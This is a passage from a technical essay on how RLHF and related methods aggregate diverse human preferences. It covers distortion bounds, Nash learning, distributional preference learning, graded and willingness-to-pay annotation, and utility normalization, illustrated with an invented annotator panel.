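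One choice each from many people doesn't reveal their average gap. If 73% of a population choose x, everyone may have a gap of .2, or 47% may have a gap of 1 while the rest are indifferent. The average gap is .2 in the first case and .47 in the second. Both populations produce the same votes because the logistic curve flattens as the gap grows. Increasing a person's gap from 0 to .2 raises her chance of choosing x by 23 percentage points, while increasing it from .8 to 1 adds only about one point. The vote therefore gives too little weight to strong preferences.

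If the curve were a straight line, this problem would disappear. Ioannis Caragiannis and Ariel Procaccia described a simple case in 2011, in which each person votes for one option with a probability equal to her utility for it. The expected number of votes for an option is then exactly its total utility. *Algorithmic Impact* also reports a result by Ali Shirali and colleagues on the effect of pooling: 

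pooled training differs from averaging people's individual choice probabilities by a variance term, which depends on how dispersed their preferences are. The paper, in full *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026), lists this among several studies of how RLHF serves people with diverse preferences.

Mistakes can still help a great deal. The table applies the formula to the painkiller panel, with the same utilities as before.

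| How reliably people choose | C over B | B over A | C over A | Borda winner | Condorcet winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| β = 5 | 52% | 52% | 53% | C | C |
| β = 20 | 38% | 54% | 43% | B | B |
| No mistakes | 15% | 45% | 45% | B | A |

When β is 5, the 85 annotators who prefer B to C by .05 choose B only 56% of the time, so most of their votes cancel out. The 15 who need C choose it over B 99% of the time, which gives C a narrow majority of 52%. If those 15 preferred C only mildly, it would get 46%, so the comparisons can distinguish between the two populations. As annotators choose more reliably, this information disappears and C no longer wins a majority.

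All of this assumes that people sometimes pick the worse response because the two are close in value. In Whitfill and Slocum's example, correcting an obvious spelling mistake breaks that assumption. The correction is worth very little, but the corrected response wins nearly 100% of the time, just as a response that corrects dangerous medical advice does. Asking one person repeatedly wouldn't solve this, since she would notice the spelling mistake every time.

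### The loss that no method can avoid

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, calculated how much average utility a developer can lose when people do choose according to this formula. They considered a fixed list of responses to one prompt, utilities between 0 and 1, and an unlimited number of comparisons. A method's distortion is

$$\max_{\text{populations}}\ \frac{\text{highest average utility of any response}}{\text{average utility of what the method returns}}$$

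For the painkiller panel, the ratio is .505/.4125, or 1.22, for a method that returns B, and 1.28 for one that returns A. Distortion is the largest such ratio across all possible populations, so a distortion of 1 would mean that the method always finds the best response.

The definition takes average utility as the goal. *The Sign Estimator* (2025) justifies this goal with a 1955 theorem by the economist John Harsanyi. The theorem assumes that each person's preferences between gambles, and society's, satisfy the standard axioms of expected utility. It also assumes that society treats everyone alike and is indifferent between two gambles whenever every individual is. Under these assumptions, society must rank options by the sum of individual utilities. Measuring the loss as a ratio also requires a meaningful zero point for utility. If every response were worth .5 more to everyone, nobody would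 choose differently, but the panel's ratio for B would fall from 1.22 to 1.10.

Gölz and colleagues proved that if each person makes only one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

$$\frac{\beta}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-\beta}}{1-e^{-\beta}}$$

when the list of responses is long. This is close to β/2 unless β is small. At β = 5 it is 2.53, so in the worst case a developer gets only about 39% of the average utility she could have had.

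The proof uses a population in which strong and weak preferences cancel out exactly. For example, when β is 5, about 11% of people value one special response at 1 and every other response at 0. The other 89% value the special response at 0 and every other response at .05. The first group nearly always chooses the special response, while the second group chooses against it only 56% of the time, so the overall split is 50–50. Every other pair also splits 50–50, because each person values all the other responses equally.

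The special response has an average utility of .112 and each of the others .044, a ratio of 2.52. (The ratio approaches 2.53 as the .05 and the first group shrink together.) But in every pair, each response is preferred half the time, so the comparisons don't show which response is special. On a list of 100, a method can do no better than guess, with a 1% chance of being right.

If each person makes several comparisons and the developer records who made them, she can use the fact that people who choose the special response once will choose it again. Gölz and colleagues show that the bound still holds for any method that rarely selects a Condorcet loser, a response that loses to every other by majority. Making the .05 very slightly larger turns the special response into a Condorcet loser, so such a method will rarely select it. They describe a method that uses people's repeated choices as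 arguably unnatural. But in the painkiller panel, C is the Condorcet loser when nobody makes mistakes, and it has the highest average utility. A developer who cares about average utility therefore has little reason to rule out such responses in advance.

### Guarantees for Nash learning and the Borda count

The same paper shows how much average utility a method is sure to deliver. The argument replaces the logistic curve with straight lines. The curve is steepest at a tie, where its slope is 1/4. Between 0 and β its average slope is

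$$\ell = \frac{\sigma(\beta)-\tfrac12}{\beta}$$

which is about .099 when β is 5. If P(x, y) is the share of people who choose x over y and U is average utility, then

$$P(x,y)-\tfrac12 \;\le\; \beta\left(\tfrac14\,U(x)-\ell\,U(y)\right)$$

The inequality holds for each person's choice probability because utilities lie between 0 and 1, and averaging over people preserves it. If x gets at least half the votes against y, the left side is not negative, so U(y) is at most 1/(4ℓ) times U(x). That factor equals the lower bound above. When β is 5, a response that wins even a bare majority against another has at least 39% of the other's average utility.

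Nash learning returns a policy that gets at least half the votes against any other policy, including the one with the highest average utility. Its distortion is therefore at most 1/(4ℓ), and no method that relies on one comparison per person can guarantee a lower distortion.

The Borda winner doesn't necessarily beat the best response. Its win rate against the responses in the data is at least one half, which limits how much better than the winner the average response can be. Its win rate is also at least as high as the best response's, which limits how much better the best response can be. Combining these two limits squares the factor, so for large β the Borda count's distortion grows no faster than β². Gölz and colleagues found populations in which it is close to β, about twice as high as for Nash learning. The table gives values calculated from their formulas, with a range for the Borda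 count because its exact distortion is unknown.

| β | Chance of choosing a response worth 0 over one worth 1 | Distortion of Nash learning | Distortion of the Borda count |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27% | 1.08 | 1.12 to 1.17 |
| 5 | 0.7% | 2.53 | 3.48 to 6.42 |
| 10 | 0.005% | 5.00 | 8.03 to 25.0 |

Gölz and colleagues suggest a β of about 4.6, which corresponds to a 1% chance of choosing the worst possible response over the best. Nash learning then has a distortion of about 2.34, which they call quite reasonable for a worst case. A developer could still miss more than half of the achievable average utility, and the 1% figure is assumed rather than measured.

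These guarantees are much better than those in older work on voting, which assumes that people never make mistakes. Under that assumption, the Borda count and every rule that always elects the Condorcet winner have infinite distortion. Even the best randomized rule has distortion that grows at least as fast as the square root of the number of options.

### Staying near a reference model

In the results so far, the trained model can give whichever response the method selects. In practice, RLHF keeps the model close to a reference model. Gölz and colleagues compare the model's average utility with the best that any equally close model could achieve. By this standard, the distortion of RLHF can grow exponentially with β. DPO fits the same scores, so it has the same distortion.

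Their example, with β set to 5, has three kinds of response, called popular, plain and niche here. About 94% of people value the popular response at 1, the plain one at .2 and the niche one at 0. The other 6% value the niche response at 1 and the others at 0. The average utilities are .94 for popular, .19 for plain and .06 for niche.

Suppose the popular response makes up 95% of the responses that annotators see. The scores of the other two depend mainly on how they do against it. The plain response wins 4.8% of the time and the niche response wins 6.9%. The majority prefers plain to niche, but this barely affects how often they choose either one over the popular response, because the curve is nearly flat when people have a strong preference. The 6% minority, however, reliably chooses niche over the popular response. The fit therefore gives niche a higher score than plain, although plain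 would win a direct vote 69–31.

This does harm when the developer can't train the model to give the popular response. Suppose the reference model almost never produces that response, and gives the plain and niche ones equally often. Staying close to the reference then leaves only plain and niche, and RLHF moves almost all the probability to niche. Average utility is a third of what it could have been. With β at 10, average utility in the corresponding example is lower by a factor of about 220.

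Nash learning avoids this because its policy competes only against other policies that stay close to the reference. The popular response barely matters there, so the plain response wins. Gölz and colleagues prove that Nash learning keeps the same guarantee for any reference model, however close to it the trained model has to stay.

The example depends on annotators mostly judging responses that the reference model almost never gives. Developers often generate the responses for comparison with the model they are training, which should reduce this mismatch. Gölz and colleagues leave open how high the distortion of RLHF can be when the compared responses have the same distribution as the reference model's. They know only that it can still exceed the distortion of Nash learning.

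When the two responses in a comparison are not drawn independently, the distortion of RLHF has no upper limit at any value of β. This may also matter for Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard that ranks language models by fitting Bradley-Terry scores to users' votes, because it shows new and highly ranked models more often than others. Gölz and colleagues warn that its top model could be much less useful to the average user than a lower-ranked one.

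*Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (2026) points out that Nash learning's guarantee covers the population as a whole but not its subgroups. In the painkiller panel with β at 20, Nash learning always gives B. This achieves 82% of the best possible average utility, but the 15 annotators who need C get only a tenth of the utility C would give them. Training a separate policy for every combination of groups would address this, but K overlapping groups can have as many as 2^K combinations, each with less data.

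### Worst cases and real judgements

All of these bounds describe the worst population that fits the assumptions, and the populations in the proofs are contrived, so the bounds don't predict what a typical reward model loses. In the painkiller panel, which is also invented, choosing the Borda winner loses a factor of 1.22 when nobody makes mistakes and nothing when β is 5. Measuring the typical loss would require knowing how strong people's preferences are, which ordinary comparison data omit.

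Whitfill and Slocum collected data on strength of preference by asking annotators how much money an improvement would be worth to them. In a small test with pairs of models that differed on three prompts, DPO favoured the annotator's preferred model 83% of the time, and a version trained on strength did so 90% of the time. This suggests that the loss across prompts is real but modest, at least in that setting. The test counted wrong choices but did not measure how bad they were. It also compared each result with a single annotator's preference, so it does not estimate the loss across people.

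### Learning a distribution of scores

Siththaranjan and colleagues propose a partial remedy that uses the same comparisons. Their method, distributional preference learning (DPL), trains a reward model to output a range of possible scores for each response instead of a single number. The range is meant to capture how much the response's value varies with information the model isn't given, such as who is judging.

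In the simpler of two versions, the model gives each response an average score μ and a standard deviation s. If a response's value to a randomly chosen judge follows a normal distribution, the chance that she prefers x to y is

$$\Phi\left(\frac{\mu(x)-\mu(y)}{\sqrt{s(x)^2+s(y)^2}}\right)$$

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Training makes the recorded choices as likely as possible under this formula. The second version instead assigns probabilities to ten evenly spaced scores, so the distribution can have any shape.

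DPL can show a developer how much a dataset mixes different standards. Siththaranjan and colleagues calculate the share of the total variation in scores that comes from differences between responses,

$$r^2=\frac{\operatorname{Var}[\mu]}{\operatorname{Var}[\mu]+\operatorname{average}[s^2]}$$

A low value means much of the variation comes from something not available to the model. This was tested on the HH-RLHF judgements of helpfulness and harmlessness.

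| Training data | r², average and spread | r², ten scores |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 0.89 | 0.63 |
| Harmlessness only | 0.77 | 0.53 |
| Both | 0.53 | 0.41 |

Both versions detected the mixture, but an r² of 0.53 indicates mixed data in one version and a single standard in the other. A developer can therefore interpret r² only by comparing it with results from the same version.

The test was also easier than it appears. In the original data, most prompts in the harmlessness half were attempts to provoke bad behaviour, so a model could guess the standard from the prompt. To hide the standard, Siththaranjan and colleagues had GPT-3.5 relabel a random half of the data by the opposite one. GPT-3.5 agreed with the human labels only 63% of the time when it applied the same standard as the annotators. The experiment therefore shows that DPL can detect a strong conflict that researchers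 created, but not that it can detect ordinary disagreement between annotators.

A developer can also use the spread to avoid divisive responses, by scoring each response near the bottom of its range. On the mixed data, a standard reward model scored the harmful response higher for 25% of jailbreak prompts. Scoring by the lowest 1% of the range reduced this to 20% in the first version of DPL and 13% in the second, with little or no loss of accuracy on helpfulness. The benefit came entirely from this cautious scoring, since with average scores both versions did worse than the standard model, at 31% and 32%.

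The theorem at the start of this section also applies to DPL, because DPL learns from the same anonymous comparisons. On the painkiller panel, if each response has its own average and spread, the first version of DPL can match the 55–45, 55–45 and 85–15 votes only by giving A a far wider spread than B or C. It also gives A the highest average score and C the lowest. In fact, C has the highest average utility and the widest spread, because 15 people value it at 1.00 and the rest at .40 or .45.

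Part of the error comes from the formula, which treats a judge's values for two responses as independent. In the panel these values are closely linked, because the people who most need C get nothing from A. Siththaranjan and colleagues leave open when DPL estimates the distribution of utilities accurately. They recommend that developers examine the responses with the widest spread, which is a sensible use of DPL. A wide spread is a reason to ask people how much a response matters to them, which comparisons alone cannot show.

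## Asking annotators how strong their preference is

To learn how strong a preference is, developers can ask annotators to grade the difference between two responses, rate each response separately, or say how much money the better one is worth to them. Developers can also use indirect signs, such as how quickly someone chose or how many others agreed. These approaches measure different things, and some training methods barely use the information about strength that they provide.

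### Grades and ratings

Most developers who ask about strength use a graded comparison. Nvidia's public datasets HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3 use a seven-level scale from −3 (significantly worse) to +3 (significantly better). An annotator can mark correcting a spelling mistake as a slight improvement and correcting dangerous medical advice as a significant one, whereas a plain choice would record both the same way.

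The numbers attached to the grades only put them in order. Renaming levels 1, 2 and 3 as 1, 2 and 10 would preserve everything the annotator reported. But the choice of numbers matters when a developer adds grades up. Suppose one model gives a much better response to one prompt, and another gives slightly better responses to two others. If "slightly better" counts as 1 and "much better" as 3, the first model leads by 3 to 2. If "much better" counts as 1.5, the second leads by 2 to 1.5. Nothing in the grades shows which numbers are right, so a five-point scale doesn't measure how many times stronger one preference is than another. The top grade also has no upper limit, so it covers both a response that is plainly more useful and one that keeps someone out of hospital.

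Annotators can instead rate each response on its own, and the developer subtracts one rating from the other. Equal differences in ratings need not be equal differences in value, because the step from 4 to 5 may be smaller than the step from 2 to 3. An annotator who has given a good response 5 out of 5 also can't give a better one a higher rating.

A developer can estimate the spacing of the grades instead of choosing it. Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Preferences*, treat a grade as a rounded report of a hidden quantity. If s is the difference between two responses' reward scores, and a grade covers the range from a to b, then the chance that an annotator gives that grade is

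$$\sigma(b-s)-\sigma(a-s)$$

Training adjusts the reward model and the boundaries between grades together. On held-out comparisons from HelpSteer2, the fitted model predicted the exact grade 29.7% of the time and came within one grade 72.5% of the time.

The estimated spacing is still not a scale of utility, because the logistic function ties its unit to how inconsistently annotators grade. A wide gap may mean a large difference in value or just a very consistent judgement. Khorasani, Mikkola and Grossglauser (2026) similarly argue in *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* that HelpSteer3's data do not show whether a strong grade reflects a larger gap in value or a gap that is larger relative to the noise.

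### Willingness to pay

Whitfill and Slocum measure strength of preference in money because ratios between amounts of money are meaningful. Their annotators pick the better response and then state the most they would pay to get it instead of the worse one. An improvement worth \$5 to an annotator is then worth as much to her as five \$1 improvements, if each dollar matters equally to her.

The payments were hypothetical. Whitfill and Slocum cite a 2005 meta-analysis as evidence that stated and real payments usually don't differ greatly. An annotator who overstated every amount by the same proportion would do no harm, because Whitfill and Slocum divide each annotator's figures by their standard deviation. It would be worse if annotators exaggerated the value of only some kinds of improvement, for example by naming prices for safety that they would never pay. The dataset also includes labels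 that aren't in money, from a variant of the task in which annotators assigned a reference improvement the value 1 and judged the others relative to it.

This dataset, CardinalPrefs, contains over 25,000 judgements of response pairs from Chatbot Arena and Anthropic's HH dataset. The five annotators were paid about \$15 an hour and reported that naming an amount added roughly 6–10% to the time per comparison. In one example with a high value (6.34), a user asks about common data structures and the worse response is only a spreadsheet error code. In another with a low value (0.13), both responses explain the term "nuclear family", but one is more formal and informative.

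Only one annotator judged each pair used in training. Annotators agreed with each other about 67% of the time on a small separate set. They received bonuses for agreeing, which may have encouraged them to guess others' answers instead of reporting their own valuations.

### Response time and agreement between annotators

People tend to choose faster when one option is clearly better to them, so response times can indicate strength of preference without extra work from annotators. But these times also depend on reading speed, text length and interruptions, so a single time means little by itself. At best, a developer can compare one annotator's times on similar tasks to infer which preference is stronger, but not by how much.

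Agreement among annotators is easier to interpret but requires several opinions on each pair. If all four annotators prefer the same response, a developer might treat that preference as stronger than a three-to-one split. This head-count margin indicates strength only if people disagree because the responses are close in value. In the painkiller panel, the largest majority prefers B to C, although C has the higher average utility.

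Annotators' stated grades help predict whether another annotator will agree with them, at least on easy cases. Khorasani and colleagues took HelpSteer3 pairs with at least three judgements, hid one judgement, and kept the cases in which the remaining annotators all preferred the same response. When those annotators' average grade was between 1 and 1.5, the hidden annotator agreed with them 96.4% of the time. When the average was higher, the hidden annotator agreed in all 3,929 cases. Because agreement was already complete at "better", it cannot show how much stronger a preference "significantly better" expresses.

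### How strength enters the training penalty

Llama 2's penalty is −log σ(Δ − m), where Δ is the score gap between the chosen and rejected responses and m is a required margin. With a margin of 3, a gap of 3 gives a penalty of 0.69, the same as a tie gives without a margin. DPO can use the same penalty, with β log(π/π_ref) in place of each reward score.

*Direct Preference Optimization with an Offset* (2024) calls the margin an offset and its method ODPO. The offset is α·f(score(chosen) − score(rejected)), where f is an increasing function and α controls how much the strength of preference affects the offset. Setting α to 0 gives ordinary DPO.

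In *Llama 2* (2023), Meta compared two sets of margins for its four grades, which ran from "negligibly better" to "significantly better". The margins made the reward model more accurate on pairs that annotators had found easy to separate, and larger margins helped more. They also pushed scores towards the extremes, so that responses began to split into high-scoring and low-scoring groups.

Afsharrad and colleagues describe two other ways to use grades. One multiplies the penalty by a weight, so that a strong preference counts for several weak ones. The other, which Apple's developers used in 2024, turns each grade into a probability p and trains on

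$$-p\log\sigma(\Delta)-(1-p)\log\sigma(-\Delta)$$

so a slight preference might count as a 75% chance that the chosen response is better.

Whitfill and Slocum use regression instead. If an annotator reports that response y′ is worth g more than y, the penalty for the reward model is

$$\big(r(y')-r(y)-g\big)^2$$

The DPO version, called cardinal DPO (CDPO), replaces the scores with β times the log ratios. If many people report gaps for the same pair, the fitted gap is the average of their reports.

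The choice of penalty can matter as much as the labels. If everyone in the painkiller panel compares only B and C and reports honestly, the 85 who prefer B grade it "slightly better", and the 15 who need C grade it "significantly better". The table uses typical numbers for these grades and, for regression, the utility gaps themselves.

| Penalty | Value for the 85 who prefer B | Value for the 15 who prefer C | Fitted lead of B over C |
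|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | – | – | 1.73 |
| Required margin | 1 | 3 | 2.55 |
| Weighted penalty | 1 | 3 | 0.64 |
| Probability | 75% | 95% | 0.60 |
| Squared error | .05 | .90 | −0.09 |

Only regression puts C ahead. Required margins increase B's lead because they also apply to the 85 weak preferences for B. Raising the margin for the 15 strong preferences for C wouldn't put C ahead, because the gradient of each comparison's loss with respect to the score gap is at most 1, however large the margin. Even with an infinite margin for those 15, B's lead would stay above 2.5. Weighting would put C ahead if each strong preference counted as much as six weak ones instead of three, but we can't tell from the grades which number is right.

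Meta added margins to help a reward model separate good responses from bad ones, not to settle disagreements. But a developer who collects grades so that strong preferences can outweigh weak ones will not achieve that with this penalty.

### Margins that no annotator reported

Many papers use preference strength in training without collecting it from annotators. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (2024) calculates a strength for each comparison and uses it to set the margin. *Towards Understanding the Influence of Reward Margin on Preference Model Performance* (2024) sets margins from the reward model's confidence, as a cheaper substitute for human annotation. Whitfill and Slocum group ODPO with these methods because its scores come from a reward model trained on ordinal comparisons.

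Computed margins can still improve training. *Secrets of RLHF* found that they helped little with the strongest preferences, where the scores were already far apart, but that adding them to all the data made the reward model better at predicting preferences.

The gaps between a reward model's scores cannot supply the missing information about strength of preference, because they are calculated from the same choices, and the proof that ordinal labels are insufficient applies to them too. A standard reward model trained on the painkiller panel scores B about 0.99 above C. Using that gap as a margin would train the next model to score B well above C, although C is worth more on average. You therefore can't tell from a method's formula whether it uses strength of preference. ODPO would use it if annotators reported the amounts, but regression on a reward model's gaps would not.

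### Training on willingness to pay

Whitfill and Slocum's first experiment tested whether reported amounts predict which of two models a person prefers overall. The models differed on only three prompts. Annotators chose the better response to each prompt, stated their willingness to pay, and then said which model they preferred. DPO and CDPO each set only one number, θ, the share of the time the combined system uses the first model. A method counted as correct if it gave more weight to the preferred model.

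In this setup, if each model always gives the same response to a prompt, the gap between log ratios has size β·ln(θ/(1 − θ)) on all three prompts. DPO then favours the model that wins more prompts. CDPO sets the gap to the average reported amount, counting amounts for the second model as negative, so it favours the model with the larger total.

Across 401 cases, CDPO favoured the preferred model 90.3% of the time and DPO 83.3%. The methods disagreed in only 48 cases, of which CDPO got 44 right and DPO 16. These counts overlap because either choice is marked correct when the annotator is indifferent. The figures imply that this happened in 12 cases, and that CDPO was right in 32 of the other 36.

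This is the best evidence that the reported amounts measure something real. But the annotators may have added up their own amounts before choosing a model, which would make the two answers agree more. Whitfill and Slocum also tried several designs in a pilot and expanded the one with promising results, so the difference of 7 percentage points is probably somewhat too high.

The second experiment used simulated preferences to train a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model, with a reward model in place of human annotators. CDPO learned from the exact gaps between the reward model's scores, while DPO learned only which response scored higher. CDPO raised average reward over the starting model by about 50% more than DPO did, and it did better after 2,000 training steps than DPO did after 14,000. Whitfill and Slocum infer that cardinal feedback would be worth collecting even if a developer could collect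 only a tenth as much of it. That goes too far, because the experiment shows only how useful perfect reports of strength would be. The same reward model supplied the preferences and graded the results, and the simulated gaps contained no noise, whereas the human annotators agreed only 67% of the time.

The third experiment repeated the training on CardinalPrefs.

| Measure | DPO | CDPO |
|---|---|---|
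| Held-out pairs ranked as the annotator ranked them | 51.1% | 51.6% |
| The same, weighted by willingness to pay | 52.8% | 56.7% |
| The same, weighted by importance as judged by Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 46.0% | 49.0% |
| Pairs that differ mainly in substance | 44.8% | 47.2% |
| Pairs that differ mainly in style | 66.7% | 55.6% |
| Win rate against GPT-4 on the Arena-Hard benchmark | 3.8% | 5.9% |

CDPO ranked about as many pairs correctly as DPO, but the pairs it got right mattered more. It did better on substance and worse on style, as one would expect if preference strength directs training towards important differences. Claude's importance ratings are independent evidence for this, since CDPO wasn't trained on them.

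The absolute numbers are poor, though. Ranking 51% of pairs correctly is barely better than chance, and several results are below 50%. Whitfill and Slocum accurately describe the Arena-Hard result as almost 55% more wins, but the gain is only 2.1 percentage points, and the model still loses 94% of the time. They give no margins of error for this experiment.

The results also depend heavily on β, which controls how closely the model stays to its starting point. The table uses a β of 0.1. At 0.01, CDPO ranked 65% of pairs correctly and DPO 50%, while at 0.25 both ranked only 34% correctly. CDPO was never worse than DPO on these overall measures. On tests of knowledge and reasoning such as MMLU, the two methods were nearly equal.

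Whitfill and Slocum also checked how well each method predicted the amounts on held-out pairs. CDPO's mean squared error was 56% lower than DPO's. DPO isn't trained on the amounts, so some of this improvement might come from CDPO learning their typical size rather than which differences matter.

### Ranking comparisons by strength

*ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) assumes only that, within a suitable group of comparisons, a stronger sign of preference strength usually means a stronger preference. The numbers don't need meaningful ratios or even equal spacing. For response times, a group might contain one annotator's comparisons of texts of similar length. The method sorts each group from the fastest choice to the slowest and trains the reward model to give faster choices larger score gaps.

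Suppose a group contains k comparisons, sorted from strongest to weakest, and the reward model puts the chosen response ahead by s₁, s₂ and so on. The penalty is

$$-\sum_{j=1}^{k}\log\frac{e^{s_j}}{1+\sum_{l=j}^{k}e^{s_l}}$$

Each term is the chance of picking the next comparison in the ranking from those that remain. The 1 in the denominator represents an artificial last item with a gap of zero. It keeps the gaps positive, so the model also learns which response people chose. If a group has only one comparison, the penalty becomes the Bradley-Terry penalty, so a developer can mix comparisons with and without signs of strength.

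For example, if the stronger of two preferences has a gap of 2 and the weaker has a gap of 1, the penalty is 0.72. If the gaps are swapped, it rises to 1.53. The Bradley-Terry penalty is 0.44 in both cases, because the chosen responses still score higher than the rejected ones.

In simulations with known utilities, ResponseRank matched the accuracy of Bradley-Terry training using 61–83% as much data, and it estimated the sizes of the utility gaps better. Shuffling the response times reduced the benefit, so the times contributed to it. The simulated times were noisy but depended on preference strength, and a developer can't assume that real annotators' times do too.

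Kaufmann and colleagues used real annotators' judgements from MultiPref and repeated each experiment 30 times with different splits of the data. They measured how often the reward models picked the better response on a separate benchmark, RewardBench 2.

| Sign of strength | Result on RewardBench 2 compared with Bradley-Terry |
|---|---|
| Agreement among four annotators | 3.0 percentage points better |
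| The annotator's own grade, slight or clear | 0.6 points better, not statistically significant |
| Response time | No improvement |

When it used agreement between annotators to measure strength, the method also needed about 30% fewer comparisons to match Bradley-Terry. Response time may have failed because MultiPref's annotators also spent time reporting strength, judging several qualities and writing justifications. The stated grades had only two levels, and many groups contained too few of one level to form useful rankings.

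The gains from using annotator agreement to measure strength of preference may not all come from learning strength. Pairs on which four people agree are less likely to be mislabelled, so emphasising them should improve accuracy even if every preference were equally strong. The ranking penalty also seems to reduce overfitting by itself. On MultiPref's own test set, random rankings did better than Bradley-Terry training of the same length, though they didn't help on RewardBench 2. In a small experiment with simulated robots and driving, behaviour was generally better when ResponseRank learned from exact differences in reward, but many of the gains were within the margin of error.

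### Grades in recent datasets

Public datasets now regularly record grades, but Lambert reports that training on the strength of a preference has not become standard practice. This may be because grades bring modest and uneven gains, as in recent results on HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3.

Khorasani and colleagues (September 2026) trained two Llama models on HelpSteer3 with DPO, using the human grades 1, 2 and 3 to set the margins. On 800 prompts, a separate reward model compared their responses with those from plain DPO. The 8-billion-parameter model won 54.8% of comparisons and the 1-billion-parameter model won 50.6%. Only the larger model's win rate was clearly above 50%, and even its average improvement in reward could have been zero. Each figure comes from a single training run.

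SimPO, a variant of DPO that adjusts for response length and ignores the grades, had a win rate of 58.9% with the larger model. Khorasani and colleagues' own method had a win rate of 65.3%. It combines grade-based margins with a length adjustment and a learned estimate of how uncertain the judgements are for each prompt. Without that estimate, its win rate fell to 56.6%, below SimPO's. This suggests that adding a margin for each grade achieves little by itself, though it doesn't contradict Whitfill and Slocum, who used amounts of money and a different penalty.

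Afsharrad and colleagues compared their method of estimating the boundaries between grades with margins, weights and probabilities. Across two datasets, three language models and two benchmarks, the best version of their method had the highest overall score in 7 of 12 combinations. These comparisons don't include training without grades, so they don't show whether grades are worth collecting. In a separate test that did include it, estimating the boundaries reduced errors from 433 to 282. The average error also shrank by 87%, but reward scores have no natural unit and the method penalises wide boundaries, so some of this reduction may only reflect a smaller scale.

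Another test by Afsharrad and colleagues indicates how little these benchmarks measure strength. They moved grades in the training data by one level, as if annotators had misjudged the scale. Even when they did this to every label, the model's average on RewardBench stayed between .81 and .85, compared with .84 for the original grades. They regard this as robustness to noise, which it is for predicting choices. But RewardBench only checks whether the better response gets the higher score, and counts a trivial difference as much as a dangerous one, so a reward model could learn strength much more accurately without scoring any higher. Whitfill and Slocum's held-out comparisons show the same problem, since CDPO's advantage was half a percentage point until they weighted each pair by how much the annotator would pay.

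## Combining reported strengths from different people

Even with a utility from every annotator for every response, a developer still has to decide how one annotator's numbers compare with another's. This decision determines the winner in the painkiller panel, where C comes first if the developer adds up the utilities as reported but last if the developer rescales each annotator's utilities to run from 0 to 1 before adding them.

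### Four ways to add up the same numbers

Write u_i(x) for the utility that person i reports for response x. Stretching her scale, or zero-one scaling, replaces this number with

$$\frac{u_i(x)-\min_i}{\max_i-\min_i}$$

where min_i and max_i are her lowest and highest reports. For the 55 annotators who value A, B and C at .50, .45 and .40, the new numbers are 1, .5 and 0. The 15 who need C keep their old numbers, which already run from 0 to 1.

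Another method subtracts a person's average from each of her reports and divides the result by her standard deviation, so that everyone's numbers are equally spread out. A developer could also divide each person's reports by their sum, so that they add up to 1. *Justifications of Welfare Guarantees under Normalized Utilities* (2019) describes this as a standard assumption in computational social choice, which papers usually justify briefly or by citing earlier work.

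| Method | A | B | C | Order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add the reports as given | 39.5 | 41.25 | 50.5 | C-B-A |
| Stretch each scale from 0 to 1 | 55 | 59 | 30 | B-A-C |
| Divide by each person's standard deviation | 18.4 | 27.8 | −46.2 | B-A-C |
| Make each person's reports add up to 1 | 29.3 | 30.8 | 39.9 | C-B-A |

Adding the reports as given assumes that .05 means the same to everybody. Zero-one scaling assumes that everybody gains equally from getting their best response instead of their worst. It multiplies the gaps of the 85 annotators with mild preferences by ten and leaves the gaps of the other 15 unchanged. Scaling each person's reports to add up to 1 preserves C's lead only because it treats each person's zero point as meaningful. If the 85 lowered all their numbers by .40, every gap would stay the same, but this method would pick B.

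Dividing by the standard deviation assumes that people's utilities are equally spread out, while zero-one scaling assumes they have equal ranges. The two methods can give quite different results. Suppose one person dislikes one response out of ten and finds the rest equally good, while another likes five and dislikes five. Zero-one scaling gives both of them a gap of 1 between good and bad responses. Dividing by the standard deviation gives the first person a gap of 3.3 and the second a gap of 2, because when only one response differs from the rest, the gap must be larger to produce the same standard deviation.

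*Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons* tentatively argues that this method comes closest to giving everyone an equal say. The article is mainly about how to weigh conflicting moral theories, which raises the same problem of comparing scales. It also cites Amartya Sen's objection that zero-one scaling is no fairer than other methods that treat everyone symmetrically.

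### Scaling over one prompt or many

If annotators see only two responses, zero-one scaling gives each annotator's favourite 1 and the other response 0. The totals are then vote counts, so B beats C by 85 to 15 and all information about strength is lost. Dividing by the standard deviation has the same effect. A developer who scales each comparison separately therefore ends up with majority voting, which can produce cycles. The same article shows that any method of this kind can produce them if it scales each decision separately.

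The alternative is to scale each person's reports over many prompts. Suppose that, for every annotator, the best response across all prompts is worth 1 and the worst is worth 0. The utilities in the painkiller example are then already on a zero-one scale, and C wins with 50.5. The set of responses the developer scales over can matter more than the formula she uses. But scaling over many prompts works only if annotators judge similar prompts, because it would exaggerate the mild preferences of someone who saw only trivial ones.

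Scaling also makes the result depend on responses that nobody would choose. Suppose the developer adds E, a badly written version of A that every annotator values .05 less than A. For the 30 annotators who had ranked A last, E is now the worst response, so A rises from 0 to .33 on their zero-one scale. A then wins with 65.7 against 59.6 for B. *Quantifying Inefficiency* (2024) traces this objection to Arrow's 1951 book.

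Asking people for amounts of money puts their answers in the same unit, but a dollar is usually worth less to someone who has more money. Suppose a dollar is worth .01 of utility to each of the 85 and .04 to each of the 15. The 85 would pay \$5 each to get B instead of C, or \$425 in total. The 15 would pay \$22.50 each to get C, or \$337.50 in total. B therefore has the higher total willingness to pay, although C provides more total utility. Whitfill and Slocum's method of dividing each annotator's amounts by their standard deviation removes this effect of wealth, but it also removes any real difference in how much people care overall.

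### Harsanyi's theorem and relative utilitarianism

The best-known argument for adding up utilities is Harsanyi's theorem, which *The Sign Estimator* cites to justify average utility as a goal. The theorem uses utilities derived from choices between gambles. Under that definition, the 15 annotators' utility of .10 for B means they are indifferent between getting B for certain and a gamble with a 10% chance of C and a 90% chance of A.

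Under the theorem's assumptions, society's utility W depends only on the individuals' utilities, because society is indifferent whenever every individual is. A gamble gives each individual the probability-weighted average of the utilities of its outcomes, and it must do the same for society. Only a weighted sum (plus a constant) turns averages into averages for every possible gamble, so

$$W(x)=\sum_i w_i\,u_i(x)$$

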